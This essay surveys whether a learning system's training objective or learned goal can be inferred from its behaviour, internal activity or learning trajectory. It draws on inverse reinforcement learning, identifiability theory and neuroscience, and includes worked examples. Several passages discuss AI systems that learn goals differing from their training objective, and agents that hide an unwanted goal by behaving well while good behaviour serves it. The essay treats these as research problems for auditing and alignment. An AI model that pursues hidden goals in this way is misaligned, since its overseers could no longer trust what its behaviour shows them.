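# Can the objectives a learning system was trained on be identified from its internal activity?

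## What is to be inferred, and from what data

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units with adjustable connections between them, and training is the process that adjusts those connections. The engineers who train a network choose some quantity for the adjustments to raise or lower, such as the error on a collection of labelled photographs or the points scored in a game. Many neuroscientists think brains learn in a similar way, by changing the connections between neurons to reduce some error or other quantity. Nobody chose that quantity or wrote it down, but neuroscientists do have recordings of neurons at work. AI researchers have far better recordings, since they can read out every unit of a network they hold. Neuroscience and machine learning now share the problem of whether anyone can work out from such recordings which quantity shaped the connections, and much of the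 vocabulary for this problem comes from economics.

The quantity to be inferred is the system's *objective*, which researchers call a loss if learning lowers it and a reward if learning raises it. Theorists of the senses often use coding efficiency as the objective, which is roughly how much information a group of neurons carries about a stimulus per unit of energy it uses.

### Objective, learning rule and architecture

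An objective has no effect without a *learning rule*, which changes the network's connections. Backpropagation, the standard rule in machine learning, works back from the output to compute how much a small change in each connection would alter the error. The much cruder Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends fire together, regardless of any error. The *architecture* is how many units there are, which ones connect, and what each does with its input. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues urged neuroscientists to describe brains in terms of objectives, learning rules and architectures. Part of the attraction is brevity. An engineer can write down all three for an artificial network in a few pages, while nobody may be able to give a readable account of what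 each of its millions of trained connections contributes.

The objective, the learning rule and the architecture are hard to separate in data. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that a cost function does not by itself predict how a brain reaches the minimum. Theorists usually also assume that the brain takes the steepest way down. But which way is steepest depends on how one measures the distance between two settings of the connections (the "metric"), and that choice has so many free parameters that Surace and colleagues doubt how much such theories predict. Inferring the learning rule from neural changes has the same problem. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) note in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* that it is hard to work out on paper what pattern of neural change a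 given rule would leave without also knowing the architecture and the loss.

There may also be no single objective to find. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between regions and change over development. Some learning is hard to describe as optimising an objective at all. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give the example of the Hopfield network, a model of associative memory with a Hebbian rule, which is useful because of the stable patterns it settles into, not because it reduces a loss. They also warn that if a theorist may pick any objective, "to behave exactly as this brain was seen to behave" will fit every experiment without explaining any. A proposed objective therefore has to account for a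 lot while staying simple.

### What shaped a system and what it now pursues

The *training objective* is what a system was trained on, and the *learned goal* is whatever the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made this distinction central to AI safety, using the terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective". Its toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn exactly the same reward, and training does not favor either. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would go to the doors and the second to the red objects.

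So someone who can read the reward in the training code still does not know the learned goal. Knowing the learned goal doesn't identify the reward either. Even if an investigator establishes beyond doubt that the agent goes for red things, the reward in training could have been for red things or for doors, because either would have produced this agent. The reward and the learned goal can differ because, once training stops, what the agent does depends on its connections and its input, and the training objective has no further influence on it. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an analogy, though they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Selection favoured genetic fitness, but it produced people who sometimes decide against having children.

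Many systems have a training objective but no learned goal in any interesting sense. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer selected it for that, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues think ordinary image classifiers are generally like the cap. They reserve "mesa-objective" for systems that run an internal search and score the options against a criterion represented inside them. "Learned goal" is a looser term that covers any stable tendency to steer towards an outcome. Neuroscientists who ask what a circuit optimises mostly want to identify the training objective, whereas AI developers already know the training objective but not the learned goal.

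### Identifiable, partially identifiable, or short of data

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish two ways an inference can fail, which Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. A question has an identification problem if it could not be answered even by someone who knew the full probability distribution behind the observations, which amounts to having unlimited data of that kind. If the full distribution would answer the question but the available data don't, the sample is too small. More observations solve only the sample-size problem. Manski says that solving an identification problem requires either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

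*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) describes how Philip Wright realised in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped the wrong way, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More prices and quantities from the same market would only have traced the same misleading curve more precisely. Lewbel's definition of identifiability applies directly to learning systems. Let φ be everything one could learn from unlimited data of the type available, and θ what one wants to know, here an objective. Then θ is *identifiable* if, given the model, only one value of θ is consistent with φ. Identifiability therefore depends on the model, which for Lewbel includes every assumption about how the data arose. For a learning system, these include assumptions about the learning rule and the architecture.

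If φ narrows θ only to a set of alternatives, θ is *partially identifiable*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this for rewards, where two different reward functions can call for exactly the same expert behaviour, so that no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. They add that a unique answer is often unnecessary, because the ambiguity doesn't matter if every remaining candidate would lead to the same outcome in the intended use. Whether the ambiguity between "doors" and "red things" is harmless, for example, depends on the environment where the agent will be used next.

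### The kinds of data

The easiest evidence to obtain is behaviour, meaning what the system does in response to its inputs. *Internal activity* is the firing of neurons or, in an artificial network, the activations of its units. A recording of this activity made after learning has finished is a *snapshot*, and a series of recordings made during learning is a *learning trajectory*. Researchers may also have the weights, which are the strengths of the connections. In a brain, these are the strengths of synapses, which are very hard to measure at scale. Researchers can also intervene by silencing some neurons, overwriting an activation, or changing the reward partway through learning.

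Skalse and colleagues rank such sources by which objectives they can distinguish, where two objectives are indistinguishable if they would produce identical data. One source is at least as good as another if it can distinguish every pair of objectives that the other can. Anything computed from a source therefore cannot distinguish objectives that the source itself cannot. From a finished network's weights and architecture, one can compute its activity and behaviour on every input, as well as the effect of silencing a given unit. So if two training objectives lead to exactly the same final weights, no snapshot can distinguish them, and neither can any behavioural test or any intervention that leaves learning switched off. The ranking is less useful in practice for a brain, because nobody has its weights.

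Training a system further can reveal differences that its current activity does not show. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) studied recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another, with wiring so constrained that four numbers determine everything the network computes. Six further numbers have no effect on activity or output and only influence how the weights will change in later training. Ger and Barak built two networks with the same values for the first four numbers but different values for the other six. The networks' internal dynamics and outputs matched, even when noise was added to the input. When both networks were then trained on the same task, one stalled on a long plateau and the other did not. The hidden difference was in the wiring, and both networks had the same objective, so this result gives only general support for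 observing a system as it learns rather than at a single point in time.

In another experiment, they trained a network of this kind on one task, then on a second, then on the first again. Under plain gradient descent, all ten numbers returned exactly to the values they had after the first round, leaving no trace of the second task. Adding noise to the training targets prevented this, and networks with nonlinear units retain such traces more readily, so one shouldn't expect training history to vanish this completely in general. Still, the experiment shows that a stretch of training can leave no trace in the quantities that govern both what a network does and how it will learn.

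Nayebi and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kunin and others on a related task, identifying learning rules from snapshots of brain activity. In adult macaques passively viewing images, time-averaged responses from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, were not enough to separate many classes of learning rule, even with the architecture held fixed.

### One weight, two objectives

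A network with a single weight w shows how the objective and the learning rule get confused. The network multiplies its input by w and must learn to turn the input 1 into the output 2, so the correct weight is 2. The weight starts at 0. The objective could be the squared error, (w − 2)², or the absolute error, |w − 2|. The learning rule is gradient descent, which multiplies the slope of the objective at the current weight by a step size, here 0.1, and moves the weight that far downhill.

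At w = 0 the squared error has a slope of −4, so the weight increases by 0.4. At w = 0.4 the slope is −3.2, so the weight increases by 0.32, and the steps keep shrinking as it approaches the target. The absolute error has a slope of −1 everywhere below the target, so each step there is 0.1.

| Objective | Learning rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Gradient descent | 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.976 |
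| Absolute error | Gradient descent | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Squared error | Sign of the gradient only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Squared error and absolute error both have their minimum at w = 2, so a snapshot taken there is the same under either objective, and recording it repeatedly would not help. The trajectory distinguishes them, even for an observer who doesn't know the step size, provided it is constant. Under squared error the remaining distance to the minimum shrinks by a fifth at every step, while under absolute error it shrinks by a fixed amount.

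The third row is a counterexample. The objective is still the squared error, but the learning rule uses only the sign of the slope, so the weight moves 0.1 at a time and follows exactly the same path as it does with the absolute error. An observer who sees 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 can't identify the objective without already knowing the rule.

The two objectives tie at w = 2 partly because the task is simple. If the same input came with three conflicting targets, 1, 2 and 6, squared error would be minimized at their mean, 3, and absolute error at their median, 2. Someone who knew the training data could then tell from a snapshot which of the two objectives was used. A snapshot cannot distinguish objectives that share a minimum, and how many do depends on the task.

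Bredenberg and Savin prove a general version. For any objective L and increasing function σ, weights that minimise L also minimise σ(L), and any small update that lowers L also lowers σ(L). In the example, L is the absolute error and σ squares it. A trained circuit or an observed plasticity rule can therefore only partly constrain the objective. The ambiguity is fairly mild, because L and σ(L) rank every setting of the weights in the same order. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights also follow the same path for both objectives, though at different speeds.

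The objective is even harder to identify if any learning rule is allowed. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that practically any rule that reduces a loss, if it works continuously or in small enough steps, is equivalent to *natural* gradient descent on that loss. This is gradient descent with the slope first multiplied by a matrix (the inverse of the metric) that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The update only has to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the downhill direction, and Shoji and colleagues give a metric that turns one into the other. In the example, the sign-only rule is natural gradient descent on the squared error with the metric 2(2 − w).

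It follows from the theorem that any loss that keeps falling along a recorded trajectory is a candidate for the training objective, provided the metric can be chosen freely. For example, the path 0, 0.4, 0.72, 0.976 fits a network whose target is 5 and whose learning slows to a halt as w nears 2. That seems contrived, and one could rule it out for an artificial network by reading the training code, but nobody can do this for a synapse.

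### Why people want the answer

Chalk, Tkačik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, call finding out what functions neural circuits perform a central aim of systems neuroscience. The usual approach is to build a *normative model* by assuming an objective and deriving what a circuit that optimised it would do, and then to compare the model with recordings. Theorists have proposed such objectives for sensory coding, movement, prediction and memory. It is still difficult to test rigorously which of them, if any, a real circuit serves, and the one-weight example suggests part of the reason. Bredenberg and Savin observe that frameworks based on quite different ideas, such as removing noise from a signal and building a statistical model of it, can produce similar synaptic changes.

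The worry with AI systems is what they will do in circumstances their training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues describe the bad case as one where a system's abilities carry over to new surroundings but its objective doesn't, so it competently pursues the wrong objective. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons why watching behaviour may not reveal this in time. An agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the skill. And an agent with a goal its developers would reject could behave well for as long as good behaviour served that goal. They conclude that one has to look inside the agent as well. Some researchers now train language models with planted objectives so that others can try to identify them and check their answers.

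## Why behaviour alone does not fix a reward

An observer who knows exactly what an optimal agent does in every situation it can meet still can't, in general, recover its reward function, and only some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Control theorists and economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally.

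### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state and takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, a reward two steps from now counts for a quarter as much as the same reward now.

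A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent begins by taking action a. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy and looks for the reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem formally and suggested using the method to find out what reward a natural system optimises. Researchers now also try it on recorded neurons and language models.

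Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a holds those probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The left-hand side is how much the agent would lose in each state by switching to a for one step. The policy is optimal if the agent would gain nothing from any such switch.

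A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, and infinitely many other rewards may pass too. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggest the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects a reward, but the preference for wide margins comes from the analyst, not the data.

### Constants, units and shaping

If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which policies are optimal, at least in a task that never ends, because the agent collects the extra on every step regardless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policies either, because it only changes the units.

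Ng, Harada and Russell had found a less obvious case a year earlier, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its "potential", and replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Engineers use *reward shaping* to speed up learning by giving an agent extra reward for progress towards a goal. Each step from a state s to a state s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged. On a path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do those for later states, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling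 it or adding a constant, may change the best policy in some environment.

A world with two states, A and B, shows how misleading a shaped reward can look. At every step the agent chooses which state to be in next, and it earns 1 for each step that ends in B. The discount factor is 0.5. The shaped reward uses the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. The last two columns of the table give Q, the discounted total reward for taking the step and acting optimally afterwards.

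| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A→B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B→B | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| B→A | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |

Under either reward, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. But with the shaped reward, the agent loses a point on every step it spends in B. It stays because leaving would lose it 4 points at once, and the 3 points for coming back would arrive a step later and count for half. Someone who only watches the agent can't tell whether it is gaining points in B or losing them as slowly as it can.

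### What a noisy agent reveals

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, if it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the actions. Such an agent takes action a in state s with probability

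π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

An observer who knows λ can therefore calculate how much better one action is than another. In the two-state world with λ = 1, the agent goes to B about 73% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 1.

Even so, the reward remains open. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v on the states can serve as the agent's value function. For each choice of v there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy, namely

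f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′) + v(s),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ and the sum runs over all next states. Counting shows why. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state's value.

In the two-state world, setting v to about 2.63 in both states recovers the original reward, and setting it to 2.63 in A and −1.37 in B gives the shaped one. Setting it to 0 in both gives a reward of −0.31 for going to B and −1.31 for going to A. An agent with this reward can ignore the future, because every state has the same value. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. The policy and the value function together would determine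 the reward, so reading values from inside the agent would help a great deal.

### Adding a second environment

Manski's two remedies for an identification problem, stronger assumptions and a different kind of data, both work here. If the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state and not on its action, observing one noisy agent in the two-state world is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

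The other remedy is to watch two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in environments where actions have different effects. Each agent's policy is compatible with a whole family of rewards, one for each v, and the true reward has to belong to both families. Cao and colleagues show that this leaves only a constant free if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". Suppose that two functions w and w̃ on the states satisfy

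w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a)w̃(s′)

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second problem. The pair is value-distinguishing if this can only happen when w or w̃ is constant. In other words, no shaping that goes unnoticed in one problem also goes unnoticed in the other, apart from adding a constant. There are nk equations here and only 2n unknowns, so the condition will hold if the actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways.

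Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the equations as a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, it is enough to check that a smaller matrix has rank n − 1. This matrix is built by subtracting each action's transition matrix from that of a fixed reference action and stacking the differences. In the two-state world the difference has two identical rows, (1, −1), so the rank is 1, as required, and an impatient agent and a patient one would be enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

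The two rewards in the table lead to different behaviour when the discount factor is 0.9. An agent with the original reward still goes to B. An agent with the shaped reward now moves to A and stays there, because it would lose 10 points in total by staying in B and only 4 by leaving.

Some ambiguities, however, remain no matter how many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state changes unaffected by the agent or anything else in the model. Weather and stock markets are common examples. A farmer may be happier on sunny days but cannot change the weather, so the farmer's choices need not reveal that preference. The rank test also needs accurate transition probabilities, because a small error in them can change the rank of a matrix.

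Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. They assume a perfectly optimal agent and a reward that depends only on the state. They call the choice of constant and units "representational" ambiguity, which no experiment can remove and which they consider superficial. They call the remaining ambiguity "experimental", because observing the agent in other environments can remove it. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at a square y, which it passes through when doing so adds no steps. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it is rewarded there too.

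If the observer can make any action lead to any state, a few environments are enough to place every state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, between staying and switching. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state lies on the scale. The observer can test all the remaining states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error.

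Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could change a 10-by-10 grid only by adding walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square's reward.

### Which ambiguities matter when the environment changes

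An economist who wants to know how a tax on share trading would affect a market can't rely on how investors trade now, because the tax would change how they trade. Rolland and colleagues use this example to explain why economists want to know investors' rewards and not only their habits. An observer who only wants to predict the same agent in the same environment doesn't need to know its reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for the standard models of how agents choose, ambiguity about the reward does no harm as long as the inferred reward is used in the environment where it was inferred. They find no such guarantee for a new environment.

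One such ambiguity arises when an action has several possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues note that only the average reward over those outcomes affects behaviour. Suppose an action leads to A half the time and to B half the time. A reward of 1 for landing in B and 0 for landing in A has the same average as the reverse. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to B, the action is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. We also cannot infer from behaviour the reward for steps that are impossible now but may become possible later.

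| Change to the reward | New dynamics, same discount factor | Same dynamics, new discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Best policy unchanged | Best policy unchanged |
| Multiply by a positive number | Best policy unchanged | Best policy unchanged |
| Shape a reward that depends on where each step ends | Best policy unchanged | Best policy can change |
| Shape a reward that depends only on state and action | Best policy can change | Best policy can change |
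| Move reward between the outcomes of an action | Best policy can change | Best policy unchanged |

The theorems in the two rows on shaping seem to conflict because they define reward differently. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is undetectable in every environment, yet Cao and colleagues can detect it with two environments. In the older theorem, the extra reward depends on the state where a step ends, so it adjusts when an action leads to a different state. Cao and colleagues attach the reward to the state and the action, so the extra reward stays at a value that was correct only for the old dynamics.

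Training an optimal agent in a new environment doesn't always require identifying a unique reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition on three environments under which any reward that fits the experts' behaviour in two of them will also produce an optimal agent in the third.

### When the agent may be irrational

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its reward to its actions. This is doubtful for people, who make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes an agent by two unknowns, a reward and a *planner*, which is any function that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

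Without restrictions on the planner, behaviour rules out no reward whatsoever. For any policy and any reward there is a planner that connects them, since a planner may ignore the reward and always put out that policy. This looks like a cheat, and scientists normally deal with cheats by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, and give three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

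- The agent has a reward of zero and a planner that always puts out the observed policy.
- The agent greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets 1 for doing whatever it in fact does.
- The agent greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and loses 1 for doing whatever it in fact does.

Any explanation of the policy contains a program for it, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy, and each absurd one needs only a few extra lines on top of it. The sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well. If a planner p and a reward R produce the policy, so does the planner that does the opposite of p, with the reward −R, and describing this second pair takes hardly any more code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants a thing and pursues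 it imperfectly from someone who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify how much of each such shift is bias and how much is taste, which takes a lot of detail that people disagree about. They acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that one can invent languages in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

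Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that seeks the worst outcome in one maze may seek it in every maze. Amin and Singh's method works only because they assume that the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. The possibility that the agent seeks the worst outcome is less of a problem when the question is what it was trained on and someone observed it before training. Training is supposed to raise the reward, so if the agent got steadily worse on some reward, that reward is probably not the one it was trained on.

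An observer's assumptions can be wrong. For example, most methods assume that agents discount the future at a constant rate, but much research suggests that people don't. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some errors, but that a small mistake about the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

The two-state world shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent has the original reward and a discount factor of 0.52, but the observer believes the discount factor is 0.5. Shaping with Φ(B) = 100 instead of 4 gives a reward that fits the agent's behaviour perfectly at 0.5. At the true value of 0.52, the best policy for that reward is to go to A and stay there, the opposite of what the agent does. Because the potential can be arbitrarily large, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can cause this reversal.

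### Predicting an agent whose reward is known

Even knowing the reward would not always be enough to predict the agent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) let the observer see the agent's decisions, their results and the measured utility. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. The observer doesn't know which causes are in the agent's model.

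Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Doctors consider using it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the training data. In one, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. Both models fit the AI's record equally well, so nobody can tell from the record which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

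In other cases the data do rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this when the change sets a variable to a known value. A decision is easier to rule out if that value was common in training, and data from more environments can only narrow the range of possibilities. If the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded.

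The bounds also cover an agent that learned to pursue something correlated with the measured utility, like the maze agent that learned to head for red things. In the medical example, let the gap be the AI's expected utility from treatment 1 minus its expected utility from the other treatment. The gap lies between −1 and 1, and to rule out the other treatment, the observer has to show that the gap is above zero. If the AI pursues the measured utility, the data only guarantee that the gap is at least −0.4. If it pursues a stand-in that indicates health at least 90% of the time when the real measure does, this lower bound falls to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the two are related, the bound falls to −1, the gap's minimum possible value, so the data guarantee nothing about the gap.

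## What access to the internals adds in theory

Examining an agent's internals can reveal which of two rewards it was trained on even when its behavior is the same under both, but only if the agent stores numbers that differ between them. In the two-state world of the previous section, the agent goes to B and stays there under both rewards, although each step in B gives it 1 under the original reward and −1 under the shaped one.

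### Reading a reward from stored values

Suppose the agent keeps a table of its action values, Q, and an investigator can read it. The entry for staying in B is 2 under the original reward and −2 under the shaped one. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the investigator can recover the reward by subtraction:

R = Q − γV(next state).

V(next state) is the highest action value listed for the next state in the same table. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the original reward for staying in B comes to 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the shaped reward comes to −2 − 0.5 × (−2) = −1.

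The agent could act well without the whole table, though, by storing only how much better it is to go to B than to A. In state B this difference is 2 − 1 = 1 under the original reward and −2 − (−3) = 1 under the shaped one, and in state A it is also 1 under both. Shaping changes all the action values in a state by the same amount, so it cancels out of every difference between them. Someone who read every number in this agent's memory still couldn't tell whether the agent gains or loses a point in B.

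Some learning methods store action values, while others adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without needing values. Many systems pair an "actor", which picks the actions, with a "critic", which estimates the value of each state during training. If one knows how noisy the actor is, the formula of Cao and colleagues would determine the reward from the actor and critic together. But the actor can run without the critic, and engineers often delete the critic after training.

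Even a perfect reading of an agent's values gives only the reward those values imply, which may differ from the reward used in training. If the maze agent of Hubinger and colleagues stored values, the values it computed in a maze with blue doors could show whether it now treats doors or red things as rewarding. They could not show which of the two it was rewarded for in training.

### What a probe has to get right

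Any values that a neural network or a brain holds are probably spread over many units rather than stored in a table, so the investigator needs a probe, a small model trained to read a stated quantity from the activations. Training a probe for Q requires examples in which Q is already known, and calculating Q normally requires knowing the reward. Without such examples, the investigator can look for a signal that rises and falls with value, but won't know its units or zero point.

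If the signal is cQ + d, with the same positive c and the same d everywhere, the subtraction gives cR + (1 − γ)d. This is the correct reward in different units, plus a constant, and neither difference matters here.

An offset that varies from state to state is a much bigger problem. If a signal is accurate in A but 4 too high in B, it turns the shaped agent's −2 and −3 into 2 and 1, which are the original agent's values. In general, an offset d(s) changes the recovered reward just as shaping with the potential −d(s) would, so the ambiguity returns in full. A neuron that responds both to value and to what the animal sees in each place could produce such an offset.

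Stored values don't reveal the discount factor either. For any discount factor the investigator assumes, the subtraction gives a reward that would produce exactly the values in the table. For the shaped agent, the reward for staying in B comes out as −1 if γ is assumed to be 0.5, −0.2 if it is 0.9, and −2 if it is 0, meaning the agent ignores the future. For the original agent, a wrong discount factor only adds the same constant to every reward, because its two states have equal value. Inaccurate values also cause errors in the recovered reward, which may be off by as much as 0.75 if γ is 0.5 and every stored value may be off by 0.5.

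### How sources of data compare

Skalse and colleagues worked out which objectives remain possible given various sources of data, assuming the data are unlimited and the environment is known and fixed. The table shows three of their results.

| What one can read exactly | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Action values | The split of an action's reward among its possible outcomes |
| Differences between action values | The same, and shaping |
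| Only which actions are best | The same, and the reward's units and how much worse the other actions are |

The behaviour of noisy agents like those Cao and colleagues study already reveals the differences in value between actions, so access to an agent's internals helps only if the agent stores the values themselves.

Human comparisons of behaviour can reveal more about the reward than internal action values do. Suppose a person compares short clips of behaviour and picks the one with more total reward, making more mistakes the closer the two totals are. With unlimited comparisons and a known formula for the mistakes, one could recover the reward for every step that can occur, including the split among outcomes that action values leave open. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the answers would show which clip is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues stress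 that this result depends heavily on the exact formula for the mistakes, and real judges may not follow it.

Combining two sources helps if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. But most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same.

The split among outcomes matters once the environment changes, and stored action values don't help determine it. Suppose that trying to stay in B has always worked. The agent's action values then contain no information about the reward for trying to stay and landing in A. If one attempt in ten now ends in A, the average reward for trying to stay is 0.9 + 0.1x under the original reward, where x is the unknown reward. That is 10.9 if x is 100 and −9.1 if x is −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's possible outcomes have changed, a reward that fits the old action values perfectly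 can give that action any average reward. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, exact action values determine it completely.

### What a learning trajectory adds

If training lowers an objective, each recorded step of learning should lower it. Many different objectives can meet that condition, as the one-weight example showed, and the direction of steepest descent depends on the metric. Surace and colleagues compare this to a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. On a sheared map of the same mountain, this method gives a different route. Describing a synapse by its strength or by the logarithm of its strength is a similar choice between maps, and the cost function doesn't determine which one to use.

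Two different objectives can predict exactly the same changes in synaptic strength. Suppose two synapses both start at strength 1, and each step of learning weakens both by a tenth, to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. One possible explanation is that both synapses use energy in proportion to the square of their strength, and learning reduces the total energy use by ordinary gradient descent. Another is that only the first synapse uses energy, and the second weakens because of cross-talk between neighbours.

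Shoji and colleagues give a recipe that turns any objective that falls along the path into one the system descends as steeply as possible:

1. Choose a candidate objective and compute its ordinary downhill direction y at a recorded point. If only the first synapse has a cost, y is (−1, 0) at the start.
2. Compare y with the step g that the system took, which is (−1, −1) apart from its size. The angle between them is 45 degrees, well within the limit of 90.
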